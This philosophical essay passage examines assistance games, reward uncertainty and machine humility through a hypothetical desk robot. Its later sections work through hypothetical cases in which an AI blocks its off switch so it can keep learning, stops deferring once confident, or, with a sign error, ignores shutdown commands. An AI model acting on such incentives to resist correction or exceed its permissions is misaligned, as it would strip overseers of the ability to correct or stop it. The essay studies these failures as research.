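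Designers could prevent this outcome in three ways. They could give cruel hypotheses a prior of zero, but the robot would then misunderstand the woman, because it would have to explain her behaviour some other way. They could count the man's preferences too, since Russell's principles refer to human preferences in general, and his wish to stay alive should outweigh her wish to see him ill. Or they could exclude sadistic and malicious preferences, as the economist John Harsanyi did when calculating social welfare. Counting the man's preferences seems the best of these. But in all three cases the designers decide what the robot should serve before it starts work, so a robot that left the tablets alone for these reasons would not itself have rejected anything.

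The problem also arises outside invented cases. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, partly because humanity includes "sociopaths and sadists". They accept that an assistant may be fine following one person's preferences if it can significantly affect only her.

### What she would want after reflection

A defender of reward learning can define θ as what the woman would want if she were fully informed and had thought the matter through, rather than what she wants now. Dale and Saad list idealised preferences of this kind among the standard targets for AI, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a similar proposal.

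This can change what the robot does. Suppose it still gives a probability of 0.91 to her wanting the tablets hidden, but also sees a 0.8 chance that she would give up that wish if she reflected on it. If reflection would never lead her to acquire the wish, the probability that her considered preferences favour hiding the tablets is 0.91 × 0.2, or about 0.18. The robot now expects about −14.6 from hiding them, so it leaves the drawer alone.

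The reflection is hers, though, and in this case she hasn't done it. The robot has predicted her verdict, much as a lawyer can predict that a jury will acquit a defendant the lawyer thinks is guilty. The robot might make its prediction by working through the considerations as she would, which would look more like deliberation. But it would have to give each consideration the weight she would give it, and adopt her conclusion even if it was cruel.

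It might be cruel. Full information and consistent reasoning would remove a wish that rests on a mistake, such as a false belief about who reported her, but might not remove one that rests on a settled taste for revenge. A designer could also require the idealised woman to be decent, but θ would then depend on what decency is as well as on her psychology.

Dale and Saad mainly discuss debunking arguments, which illustrate the difference between predicting reflection and doing it. In their example, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but she no longer has any justification for it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments reason the same way about values. They claim that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, and conclude that those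 values are unjustified. Some of these arguments apply to all of morality, and others only to part of it, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of them succeed.

Suppose the robot comes across an argument of this kind against revenge. If θ stands for the woman's present wishes, the argument is irrelevant, because she wants revenge wherever that wish came from. If θ stands for her idealised wishes, the argument matters, but only as something that might persuade her. The robot would have to predict how she would respond to it, and could do so without judging whether the argument is good.

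### Uncertainty about what is right

An agent that was uncertain about what is right, and not about what someone wants, would have to ask whether the argument is any good. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop a theory for such agents in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The agent gives each moral theory a credence. Where the theories can be compared on one scale, the agent should choose the action a with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

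EC(a) = Σ P(T) · CW(a, T),

where P(T) is the credence in theory T, and CW(a, T) measures how strongly T supports the action.

Suppose the desk robot is sure that the woman wants the tablets hidden. It has 0.7 credence in the theory that it should always do what its user wants, and 0.3 in the theory that it must not endanger anyone. Hiding the tablets scores 10 on the first theory and −100 on the second, so its expected choiceworthiness is (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −100) = −23. Leaving them alone scores 0. The robot therefore refuses, even though it is certain of her wish and thinks it should probably obey.

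Dale and Saad discuss a rival rule, My Favorite Theory, under which the agent acts on the theory it finds most credible. A robot using this rule would hide the tablets because it would ignore the stakes under the less likely theory. Expected choiceworthiness accounts for the stakes, but it needs a common scale. If the second theory's score were −10 instead of −100, the total would be 7 − 3 = 4, and the robot would hide the tablets. Boutilier found the same difficulty with averaging utility functions, and here too, watching the woman would not reveal the right scale.

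Moral uncertainty is the best of the replies considered in this section, because it lets the robot represent both that the woman wants something and that doing it would be wrong. But the formula covers only what to do once the robot has its credences, and how much the reply achieves depends on where those credences come from. If the robot set them by surveying people's moral opinions, it would again be estimating what people think. If it changed them because it found a flaw in an argument or a counterexample to a principle, it would be doing much of what people do when they reconsider their values.

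Philosophers also disagree about what endorsement is. Moral realists, in Korsgaard's classification, hold that moral claims have authority over us if they are true. For a realist, a robot that correctly judges a moral theory to be true has already settled whether to accept the theory's demands. Korsgaard thinks that whether the agent can make those demands on herself is a further question. Estimating an objective is therefore closest to endorsing it on a realist view, and only when the robot is estimating what is right.

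Designers may have good reason not to build such a robot. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that revises its values in response to debunking arguments could come to question any attempt to align it with human values, since it would know that people had influenced those values for their own reasons. They would rather AI systems change their values too little than too much, because a bad revision could make almost any powerful system dangerous. On this view, the desk robot's inability to reject θ is partly a safety feature, though it does not protect the man with the tablets.

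### Caring about "whatever is right"

Michael Smith's objection in *The Moral Problem* (1994) applies to an agent whose only basic aim is to do what is right. Smith considers someone whose motivation and vote both change after an argument convinces her that she was wrong about politics. One possible explanation is that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right, so she is motivated to do whatever she currently judges to be right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends. In his view, a person who cared about her children only because it was right would have made a fetish of morality. Brian Weatherson later used the objection against the idea that people should hedge between moral theories.

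A common reply is that the desire to do what is right can exist alongside direct concerns and motivate us when they fail. A nurse at the end of a night shift may have no sympathy left for a rude patient and may look after him properly only because she knows she should. There is nothing wrong with her motive. Someone who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong also seems to need this general desire, since she can hardly care directly about an answer she doesn't yet have. But Smith's objection still applies to an agent who has only the general desire.

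The desk robot's aim, to serve whatever the woman prefers, has the same form. In people, a motive of this form is often admirable. A father who buys his daughter whatever she would like for her birthday shows affection, and we would think less of him if he bought only what he enjoyed. Another example comes from Korsgaard, who uses it to explain how Hobbes and Pufendorf understood obligation. A philosophy student may take a logic course because it is useful, because she fears losing her degree, or simply because her department requires it. Korsgaard regards the last as an appropriate motive for a student under the department's authority.

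But the father would not buy his daughter a gun, and the student would object if her department required a course in forging references. The father can safely care about whatever his daughter likes, and the student about whatever her department requires, because they also care about other things. The robot cares about nothing else, so it treats a wish for a clear desk and a wish for a colleague to fall sick as inputs of the same kind.

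Smith's complaint doesn't show that the robot has the vice he describes, because the complaint is about what a good person would be like, and Russell's machine is not supposed to have a character or interests of its own. But the robot's aim is worse than the moral fetishist's in one respect. Someone who cares only about doing what is right will do it as long as their moral beliefs are true, whereas the robot can have accurate beliefs about the woman and still hide the tablets.

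### An aim that passes its own test

The remaining defence is that the robot might endorse its fixed aim of serving θ, even though it does not assess each θ it discovers. AI alignment researchers use the related concept of a reflectively stable aim, which an agent would choose to keep when given the chance to change it.

Suppose an engineer offers the robot a patch that would stop it from ever touching anyone's medicine. The robot predicts what would happen with and without the patch, and scores each result by its present aim. Without the patch, it expects to hide the tablets, which scores 7.3. With the patch, it expects a score of 0, so it declines, and its aim is stable. The robot keeps its aim only as a means to the outcomes that score highest under that aim. The willing addict is similar in that he would act to restore his craving if it faded, but he also wants to be the kind of person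 who has the craving.

A robot built to protect the man's health would pass the same test. It would decline a patch that made it serve the woman, because with that patch it would do worse by its present aim. Since both aims pass, passing cannot show that either is worth having. Failing doesn't show that an aim is bad, either. As Dale and Saad point out, a plausible view about what matters need not recommend itself in all circumstances. If the woman hated having a robot study her for clues, a robot that followed a fixed list of chores might serve her better. The desk robot would then have reason to replace its aim with the list, but this reason would also come entirely from its present aim.

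A critic could answer that people are in the same position as the robot. Watson himself says that no one can step back from all her values at once, because she would have nothing left to judge them with. Hume thought it was to morality's credit that we approve of our moral sense when we use it to judge its own origins. If this self-approval is good enough for people, the critic may say, it should be good enough for the robot.

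The difference is that a person's values can fail her own assessment of them. She can judge her ambition by her sense of fairness, and her sense of fairness by how it affects her friends. She can discover that she holds a value only because it suited somebody else, and lose her commitment to it as a result. An assessment of an aim is critical if it could have rejected the aim for reasons that the aim did not supply, and the robot's comparison could not have done that.

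Arbital's article on fully updated deference discusses a more radical doubt, in which an AI believes that its meta-utility function ΔU is flawed and will lead it to the wrong answer however much evidence it considers. Nobody has shown how to build such an AI. Even if someone did, its answer would count as wrong only relative to the utility function that ΔU itself defines as the true one. A robot with this doubt could suspect that it will always misjudge what the woman wants, but not that serving her wants is a mistake.

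Dale and Saad propose a design that would at least add other grounds for refusal. They would give power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks and let it act only when agreement among them is high. Their example uses three copies of GPT-4, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a defender of moral duties, and a believer in common-sense morality. If the desk robot needed the consent of all three, one vote against would keep the tablets in the drawer. But each member might hold its own view as uncritically as the desk robot holds its aim, so this may be several agents restraining one another rather than one agent assessing itself. Watson is similarly inclined to think that a person divided deeply enough between standpoints has no standpoint at all.

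## Does humility require awareness of one's own limits?

An agent that cannot question its aim might still be humble about how well it understands that aim. Russell claimed something like this for his machines in his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, where he called the second principle, the machine's uncertainty about human preferences, "a law of humility, if you like". In this sense, a robot is humble if its posterior over θ is spread out, and the opposite of humility is the single-minded pursuit of one objective.

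This kind of humility shrinks as the robot learns. The host asked Russell what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell answered that he wants the robot to learn more about our objectives, and that it will "only become more certain as it becomes more correct". People need not become less humble as they learn, and some of the people we most readily call humble are experts.

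In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said that common kinds of reinforcement learner contain no representation of their objective, so they cannot wonder whether it is the wrong one. The desk robot represents several candidate objectives, which is a precondition for that sort of doubt, but it is uncertain only about which of them is the woman's.

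Anca Dragan, who worked with Russell on assistance games, uses "humble" almost as a synonym for "uncertain". In a 2024 article for Skeptic, the journalist Maggie Jackson describes two videos from Dragan's laboratory. In both, a robot arm carries a coffee mug high above a table and a student pushes the arm down. A standard arm returns to its old path as soon as he lets go. An arm that is uncertain about its objective treats the push as information about what he wants, and carries the mug the rest of the way a few inches above the table.

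Dragan told Jackson that with uncertainty, "you're not sure of yourself anymore, and you realize you need more input". This goes beyond Russell's definition by adding self-doubt and a realisation that one lacks something. But the arm in the video needs only probabilities for how Ellis wants his mug carried.

Philosophers have more demanding theories of humility. They developed these theories for people, so the verdicts below come from applying them to the desk robot.

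### Knowing that one does not know

When someone mentions a book that everybody is supposed to know, many people nod and hope for the best. Mary, a well-read woman described by the writer Leah Hager Cohen, says she has never heard of it. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, use her to introduce their account, on which humility consists in paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Limitations include gaps in knowledge, bad eyesight, poor arithmetic and a habit of jumping to conclusions. The attention may be "just implicit", but the limitation has to come to mind when the occasion calls for it. Owning a limitation typically involves four dispositions:

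- to believe that one has it, and that its bad results are due to it;
- to admit it;
- to care about it;
- to feel regret or dismay about it, without hostility.

The desk robot has a gap in its knowledge, and a generous reader could say that it attends to the gap implicitly, since it moves on to the next office when the probability is 0.7. It is harder to say that the robot owns the gap. Suppose it clears the desk at 0.8 and the woman is furious. The robot concludes that she probably wanted the desk left alone, but it has no variable for its own part in the mistake. Mary, in its place, could think that she had misread the situation.

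Engineers can make a robot signal its uncertainty, which is something like admitting a limit. In Dylan Losey's laboratory at Virginia Tech, Jackson tried a robot arm fitted with inflatable bands that swell when the robot is unsure about part of its task, such as the angle of its claw. Baehr (2022), one of Whitcomb's co-authors, argues that owning one's limitations is strongly interpersonal, which makes such signals more important. But signaling a limit is not enough to count as admitting it, since a fuel gauge also signals that a tank is nearly empty.

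The robot also feels no regret, though a defender could say that regret is typical of humility but not required for it. The robot has no love of truth for its own sake either, but this doesn't matter, because Whitcomb and colleagues require such a motive only for humility to be an intellectual virtue, not for a person to have the trait. The robot fails to count as humble because it doesn't believe that the limitation is its own. Whitcomb and colleagues' theory predicts that humble people will defer more often to those who lack their limitations, but deference can have other causes.

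Church (2016), in *The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility*, requires less. He defines humility as accurately tracking what one could blamelessly take to be the standing of one's own beliefs, meaning how well evidence or other justification supports them. This tracking can be subconscious. By including "blamelessly", Church excuses people like a shopper who trusts product reviews that the manufacturer has secretly faked. He first thought that humility meant holding each belief as firmly as it deserves, but gave this up because of cases like Tim, a hypochondriac who cannot stop believing that he has an aneurysm, although he knows that his doctors have ruled it out. Tim's belief is much too firm, but he isn't arrogant, because he judges the evidence for it correctly.

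If the robot's model of people is good, about 80 per cent of the desks it rates at 0.8 will belong to people who want them cleared. Its confidence then matches its evidence, but Tim's case counts against calling this subconscious tracking. His case shows that how firmly someone holds a belief can differ from how well he judges its support, and the desk robot holds beliefs more or less firmly without judging their support.

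If one robot's 0.8 is based on a survey of the building and another's on a placeholder prior, the first belief has better support, but neither robot represents this difference. Church's definition might excuse the robot with the placeholder, because it had no way of knowing that its belief had weaker support. But the shopper takes his belief to be well supported, while the robot does not represent how well supported its belief is.

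Allan Hazlett's account excludes the desk robot more clearly, because the robot has no second-order attitudes. In *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility* (2012), he argues that humility depends on a person's attitudes about how well founded her own beliefs are. She can reasonably believe something, on his view, while suspending judgement about whether that belief is reasonable.

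Whitcomb and colleagues object that correct self-assessment is not enough for humility. They imagine a man who knows that his opinions about current affairs are unjustified but still makes pronouncements about politics and gets defensive when anyone questions him. The desk robot, by contrast, has made no assessment of itself, though it waits, asks and declines much as a humble assistant would.

### Humility as an absence

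Robert Roberts and Jay Wood defined intellectual humility in 2007 as, roughly, an unusually low concern for one's own intellectual status. In *Humility and Understanding* (2023), they called it a "negative" virtue, the absence of vices such as vanity, arrogance, snobbery and envy. Roberts (2023) adds that humility is not itself a concern or an ability. This account is the most favourable to the robot, which has no vanity or envy and so would qualify as humble without any awareness of its limits.

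If humility is just the absence of vanity, the arm that yields to Ellis would qualify, but its uncertainty would be irrelevant. The arm that springs back is equally free of vanity, so this account cannot support Dragan's contrast between them. It would also count any object without vanity, such as a kettle, as humble.

In *What Is It to Be Intellectually Humble?* (2012), an article for Big Questions Online, Roberts describes people as highly aware of how they rank against one another, and says they are humble when love for others or for God blocks that concern. By this account, neither the kettle nor the desk robot is humble, because neither has a concern for rank that love could block.

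Church objects to the low-concern account with the case of Saul, a conceited medical student obsessed with his status, who is shipwrecked alone on an island. Saul then has no status left to care about, so he is humble on this account, even while he tells himself that all his diagnoses are right. Church finds this counterintuitive. It seems equally odd to call the robot humble because it has no status to care about.

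In *The Virtues of Ignorance* (2001), Julia Driver argues that a modest person underestimates her own worth. She regards modesty as closely akin to humility but distinct from it. Her account makes ignorance part of a virtue, but it doesn't support calling the desk robot humble, because an agent can't underestimate its worth without first estimating it. If the evidence supports a 0.8 probability that the woman wants her desk cleared and the robot assigns 0.6, it has underestimated that probability, not its own merits.

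A robot that kept an estimate of its own skill could be modest in Driver's sense. With the payoffs from the practice-desk example, a robot that put its success rate at 55 per cent instead of the true 75 would turn down work worth doing. This illustrates the problem in *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020). Ignorance of something valuable to know seems too bad to be part of a virtue, while ignorance of something trivial is compatible with intellectual excellence, which Driver thinks these virtues exclude. The robot's ignorance is hard to see as a virtue because it leads the robot to refuse worthwhile jobs.

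According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility*, knowing that you are modest seems to spoil your modesty. This puzzle is about awareness of one's modesty, not of one's limits, so it doesn't show that humility excludes self-awareness or that the robot is better off without it. Mary has to know that she hasn't heard of the book, but she need not think of herself as humble.

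### The cardiologist and her junior colleague

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) make awareness of one's limits part of a proposal for AI. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, such as those where values don't fit on one scale or nobody can list the possible outcomes. Object-level strategies, which include rules of thumb, stories about cause and effect, and formal calculations, produce candidate answers. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking missing information, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking whether a result is plausible.

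Johnson and colleagues class both intellectual humility and epistemic deference as metacognitive. Humility is awareness of what one does or does not know, and epistemic deference is willingness to defer to others' expertise. Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She shows humility when she recognises that she does not understand the symptoms. She then seeks his perspective, considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes his expertise less relevant, and defers by adopting his view.

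By this classification, deferring doesn't make the desk robot humble, and its deference may not even be metacognitive. Daphne has to choose between "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts", whereas the robot always maximises expected value, and waiting for the woman's decision is one of the options it ranks. Johnson and colleagues also say that we would not need wisdom if we lived in a textbook, where every problem had a correct answer and came with the information needed to find it. The assistance game is close to a textbook in this respect, because its designer has already listed the possible values of θ and supplied the prior.

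Johnson and colleagues suggest making AI safer by aligning machines with good strategies "rather than the 'right' values", because people disagree about values and a machine aligned to today's values might hold back moral progress. One such strategy is a bias towards inaction when an action risks harm by any of several human norms, combined with metacognitive strategies for learning those norms and avoiding overconfidence. A desk robot with this bias would leave the heart tablets in the drawer even if it was sure that the woman wanted them hidden. Someone would still have to decide which norms and harms count, so the proposal reduces the need to choose values without removing it. Theirs is an opinion article, and they do not test whether machines built this way would be safer.

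Daphne's decision can be described in two ways. In the first, she compares sources of information. Suppose a cardiologist who hasn't read the patient's history gets such cases right 70 per cent of the time, and a junior doctor who has read it gets them right 85 per cent. Daphne goes with the junior doctor. A hospital administrator could make the same comparison from the records, treating Daphne's judgement as one more source. In the second, Daphne looks for help because she notices that she doesn't understand what she is looking at.

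To learn more about which description is true, we could keep the patient and the colleague the same and change something about Daphne. Watching her consult her colleague would not tell us, and neither would watching her order another test when he is away, because anyone unsure about the patient has a reason to do that. Suppose the patient's file points clearly to one diagnosis, but Daphne learns that her coffee contained a drug that makes people overconfident. If she now asks her colleague to check her reasoning, she is responding to a fact about herself, since the evidence about the patient has not changed. If she goes ahead as usual, that suggests her earlier consultations depended only on the patients and the records.

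Even this observation is doubtful, because the hospital might have taught her a rule that drugged doctors must get a second opinion. It would be better evidence if she asked for help over several kinds of impairment that no rule covers. Johnson and colleagues say that tests of machine wisdom must judge the process as well as the outcome. Developers usually train models on their outputs, so a model could learn to make the same decisions as a wise person without being metacognitively wise. One remedy they suggest is to have a model state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only when both are right. But they also report that models often give explanations that do not match their actual reasoning, so a correct statement of strategy would not show that the model had used it.

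### If only the deference matters

One reply is that the robot's awareness doesn't matter to the people affected. Ellis wants his mug to survive, and the woman wants the robot to wait when it should. Jackson reports that in early studies, people who worked with uncertain robots did better at their tasks with less time and effort. They benefited whether or not the robots were aware of anything. The man who lectures people on politics also shows that awareness of one's limits does not guarantee good behaviour.

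People nevertheless care about why someone behaves humbly. According to *Are there Virtues of Ignorance?* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy Etc, Driver wants an account of modesty to distinguish genuine from false modesty, so the account cannot be purely behavioural. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a greedy manager who learns to own his limitations because his company rewards managers whose employees rate them as humble. Whitcomb and colleagues count him as humble but not as virtuous. His employees may have no complaint while the rewards last, but they would have reason to worry if the rewards stopped.

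The deflationary reply therefore works only if the deference carries over to new situations. Past deference is evidence of this only if its causes will still be present. The mug-carrying arm yields because it is uncertain about what Ellis wants and has a model of what his pushes mean. A robot that becomes sure enough of θ may stop deferring altogether. Suppose Ellis pushes the arm towards the table because he has noticed that its grip is slipping. If the arm's hypotheses cover only how high he likes his mug carried, it will lower the mug a little and keep going. It will have deferred to him but may still drop the mug. An assistant who knew that her own grip might fail could have understood the push as a warning and put the mug down.

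A defender of the deflationary reply could expand "behaviour" to include what a machine would do in every possible situation. Two machines that behaved alike in all of them would then serve people equally well, whatever was going on inside. But nobody can watch a machine in every situation, so to predict what it will do in untested ones, people need to know how it works and what it represents, which the deflationary reply leaves out.

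## When do reward uncertainty and self-doubt lead to different behaviour?

Two robots might both wait for the woman's permission before touching her desk. One waits because it is unsure what she wants. The other waits because it suspects that its designers made a mistake, in which case its estimate of what she wants could be wrong however confident it is. While both robots are still learning, an observer may be unable to tell them apart. Their behaviour differs once they have strong evidence about her wishes, or once they receive evidence about themselves.

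### Where waiting stops paying

In the off-switch example, clearing the desk is worth 10 if the woman wants it cleared and −20 if she doesn't. Suppose the robot has watched her for months and now gives "she wants it cleared" a probability of 0.999. Acting at once is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 20 = 9.97. Waiting for a judge who never makes a mistake is worth 9.99, so the robot still waits, but it gains only 0.02.

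Now suppose she sometimes stops the robot by mistake, because she is in a hurry or misreads its message. If this happens 5 per cent of the time when she wants the desk cleared, waiting is worth 0.95 × 9.99, or about 9.49, so the robot does better by going ahead without her.

More generally, if p is the robot's probability that an action is good and she wrongly blocks a fraction e of good actions, waiting loses 10pe on average and avoids an expected loss of 20(1 − p). Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while e is below 2(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.8, the robot would still consult her if she blocked almost half of all good actions, but at p = 0.999 it would do so only if she blocked fewer than about one in 500. A robot that becomes more confident may therefore stop consulting her even though her judgement is as good as before.

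The theorem that a robot never loses by waiting assumed a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a "noisily rational" one, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She lets an action with utility U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. If β is close to 0 she is almost always right, and as β grows her decisions come to resemble coin tosses. With β = 5, she lets the robot clear the desk 88 per cent of the time when she wants it cleared and 2 per cent of the time when she doesn't. At p = 0.8, waiting for her is worth about 7, against 4 for acting. Once p passes about 0.94, the robot stops asking.

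For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is how quickly her willingness to allow an action rises with its utility. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is what it gains because her decisions depend on U. This gain is multiplied by the variance of U, so it shrinks as the robot learns, and a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

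Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. They think the car should not offer the toddler an off switch, since the car is rightly confident about its task and the toddler could not understand a problem with its driving. But the car's confidence and its low estimate of the passenger's competence both come from its own model. If that model were wrong, the car could be just as confident with a competent adult on board, and it would ignore her for the same reason. The equation for Δ has no term for the possibility that a fault in the car is causing its confidence.

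Designers could try to keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot was most useful to the human when the spread of its belief matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra spread made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### Learning enough to stop deferring

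Another restriction of the off-switch game is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. This is the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose the woman reaches for the switch while the robot is halfway through reorganising her office. It thinks two plans for the office are equally likely to be the one she wants, and it has three options:

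- Pick a plan and carry on. This is worth 100 if the robot picks the right plan and 0 if it doesn't, so 50 on average.
- Shut down and let her finish. She is slower, but she knows which plan she wants, so this is worth 60.
- Block the switch, watch her for a week until her wishes are clear, then carry on. The delay costs 5, so this is worth 95.

The robot would shut down willingly if it had only the first two options, but the third gives it a reason to resist. In Arbital's version of the argument, an AI that can foresee that it will later learn enough to manage without people has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

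She would presumably mind having her switch blocked. If the robot counts this as a loss of 50, the value of the third option falls to 45 and the robot shuts down after all. Her control over the robot then depends on its estimate of how much she minds, which it could also get wrong.

Designers can't keep the robot deferring to a person by making it believe that it cannot learn her wishes by watching her. Arbital's article explains that the robot was willing to defer because it believed that her actions reflect what she wants, and a robot that believes this can also expect to learn from watching her. If instead no observation could ever resolve its uncertainty, it would average over the possibilities and behave as if it had a fixed objective.

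Defenders of assistance games reply that we should ask whether the robot is right to resist. If the true θ is among its hypotheses and it updates correctly, it is probably right when it concludes that switching it off would be bad for the human, who is then in the toddler's position. Resisting wrongly is a mistake, and more capable robots should make fewer mistakes. On this view, the real dangers are a prior that leaves out the true objective and commercial pressure to build machines that act effectively rather than ones with accurate beliefs, neither of which is a problem with deference as such.

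Critics accept much of this but say that it overlooks the purpose of the off switch. People want a machine that accepts correction because they expect to make mistakes when they write the prior and the rule that links behaviour to wishes. If the machine defers reliably only when they have made no such mistakes, it can't be relied on to defer when they most need it to. Greater intelligence may not help. A robot built to assume that the woman wants to get rid of everything she throws away can become extremely good at predicting what she will throw away without ever questioning that assumption.

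The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Arbital's article grants that if designers could write a prior that reliably led to what people value, they could let the AI improve itself as fast as it liked. The critics have the better argument about whether reward uncertainty protects people from design errors. But the defenders may be right that it is useful in practice, because full updating could be a long way off, and a robot that defers until then gives people time to find its faults.

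A robot may also never finish updating if the objective can keep changing, as it can in the 2026 model by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues. If there is a 0.1 chance each night that the woman changes her mind about the desk, a robot that is 0.999 confident of what she wants in the evening is only about 0.9 confident by morning. Acting is then worth about 7 and waiting for her about 8.5, even with her 5 per cent error rate, so the robot asks again every morning. But it now relies on having the right figure for how often she changes her mind.

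### When the true objective is missing

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's simpler block-building robot finishes the wrong shape because it has the wrong model of how the person acts. A robot can also have the wrong list of things a person might want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem. In the paper's setup, a person gives the robot an order in each round, and the robot uses the orders to estimate θ before deciding whether to obey. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior does at least as well as one that always obeys, but it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

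A robot that acts on its estimate of θ will carry out an order only if that order is the best choice under some θ it considers. Suppose the desk robot assumes that clearing a fraction x of the desk is worth θx, where θ may be positive or negative. If θ is positive, it should clear everything, and if θ is negative, it should clear nothing. The woman has a half-finished jigsaw on the left side of the desk and tells the robot to clear the right side. No value of θ makes clearing half the desk better than both alternatives, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and either clears the whole desk, binning the jigsaw, or clears nothing. If she repeats the order, the robot gets more evidence about how often she makes mistakes, but none of its hypotheses take the jigsaw into account.

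Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that acts on the single θ that best explains the orders so far (the maximum-likelihood estimate). When the robot's model left out features the person cared about, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still learned to do well. They conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

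Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect that its model was missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. It then takes each of those orders separately, finds the θ that best explains it, and checks whether that θ would recommend the order. With a good model, it nearly always should. If the check fails too often, the robot stops using its own estimate and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the unmodified one when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The check relies on a property of maximum-likelihood estimates, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what a robot with a full posterior could use instead.

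This check gives the robot a simple form of self-doubt. The fallback needs only a record of how badly the robot's model fits, so it can work even when the robot is sure which θ is true and has no hypothesis about what the model is missing.

However, a faulty model can pass this check. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. Suppose the desk robot has one label, "remove papers", for both filing papers and binning them. The woman files her papers every evening, and the robot correctly predicts each time that she will remove them, so its model passes. When the trial period ends, the robot starts putting her papers in the bin.

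Carey's main example is a sign error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a plus sign in place of the minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and always takes it. In the 5 per cent of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This averages to a loss of 2.5 over all games, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases together.

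Adding an off switch changes nothing, because being off is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects either 2 or 54, depending on θ, if it ignores the instruction to shut down. Its prior over θ is correct, and it may be completely unsure which value is true, but it has no uncertainty about the formula that contains θ. Similarly, if a programmer had typed 20 instead of −20 in the desk robot's payoffs, the robot could be evenly split about what the woman wants and still see no reason to ask her.

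Carey then considers a robot that is hard-coded to shut down on command. This works as long as the robot cannot avoid situations in which the command is available, but a faulty robot that can avoid them will do so. Rewarding the robot for shutting down fails because sound robots will then shut themselves down to collect the reward. Compensating it exactly for what it would lose by shutting down fails if it can gain even a little by avoiding the command. Carey recommends giving the robot a small, separately verified module that can override everything else, and ensuring that the robot has no incentive to remove it. He thinks the assistance-game framework could describe such a system, but the module's reliability would not come from uncertainty about θ.

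### A posterior compares its hypotheses only with one another

Suppose the desk robot has watched the woman handle 100 old drafts. It expects her to throw away 80 per cent of them if she wants her desk cleared and 20 per cent if she wants it left alone. Neither hypothesis is true, because she wants the drafts for one project kept and those for another thrown away, and about half belong to each. Each draft she throws away multiplies the odds in favour of "cleared" by 4, and each one she keeps divides them by 4. If she happens to throw away 55 and keep 45, the odds rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

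The robot is now almost certain of something false. The evidence should have been a warning, because someone who wanted her desk cleared would have thrown away about 80 drafts, and 55 is more than six standard deviations below that. But 55 fits the other hypothesis even worse, and Bayes' rule only compares how well the hypotheses fit. A statistician would notice that neither fits and suspect the model. The robot's posterior can't represent that suspicion unless the designer includes a hypothesis such as "something else is going on" and specifies what the robot should expect to see if it is true.

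Some philosophers think that Bayesian agents are overconfident in a deeper sense. Convergence theorems show that, under certain conditions, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule gives probability 1 to its opinions eventually converging to the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), objects that this makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory", though many people find it reassuring. Belot points out that for any such agent, infinitely many sequences of data would prevent it from reaching the truth. Agents that are open-minded in one appealing sense even fail on typical sequences, where "typical" is defined topologically and does not depend on the agent's own probabilities. Yet the agent gives probability zero to the whole set of sequences on which it would fail.

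Adam Elga replies that rational agents need not accept countable additivity, an axiom that the theorems depend on. Under this axiom, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities comes true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, a Bayesian agent can be less than certain that it will converge. Gong et al. object that the "modest" credences proposed by Elga, and later by Nielsen and Stewart, support what Gong et al. call deceptive credences, which can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Gong et al. don't regard such credences as modest.

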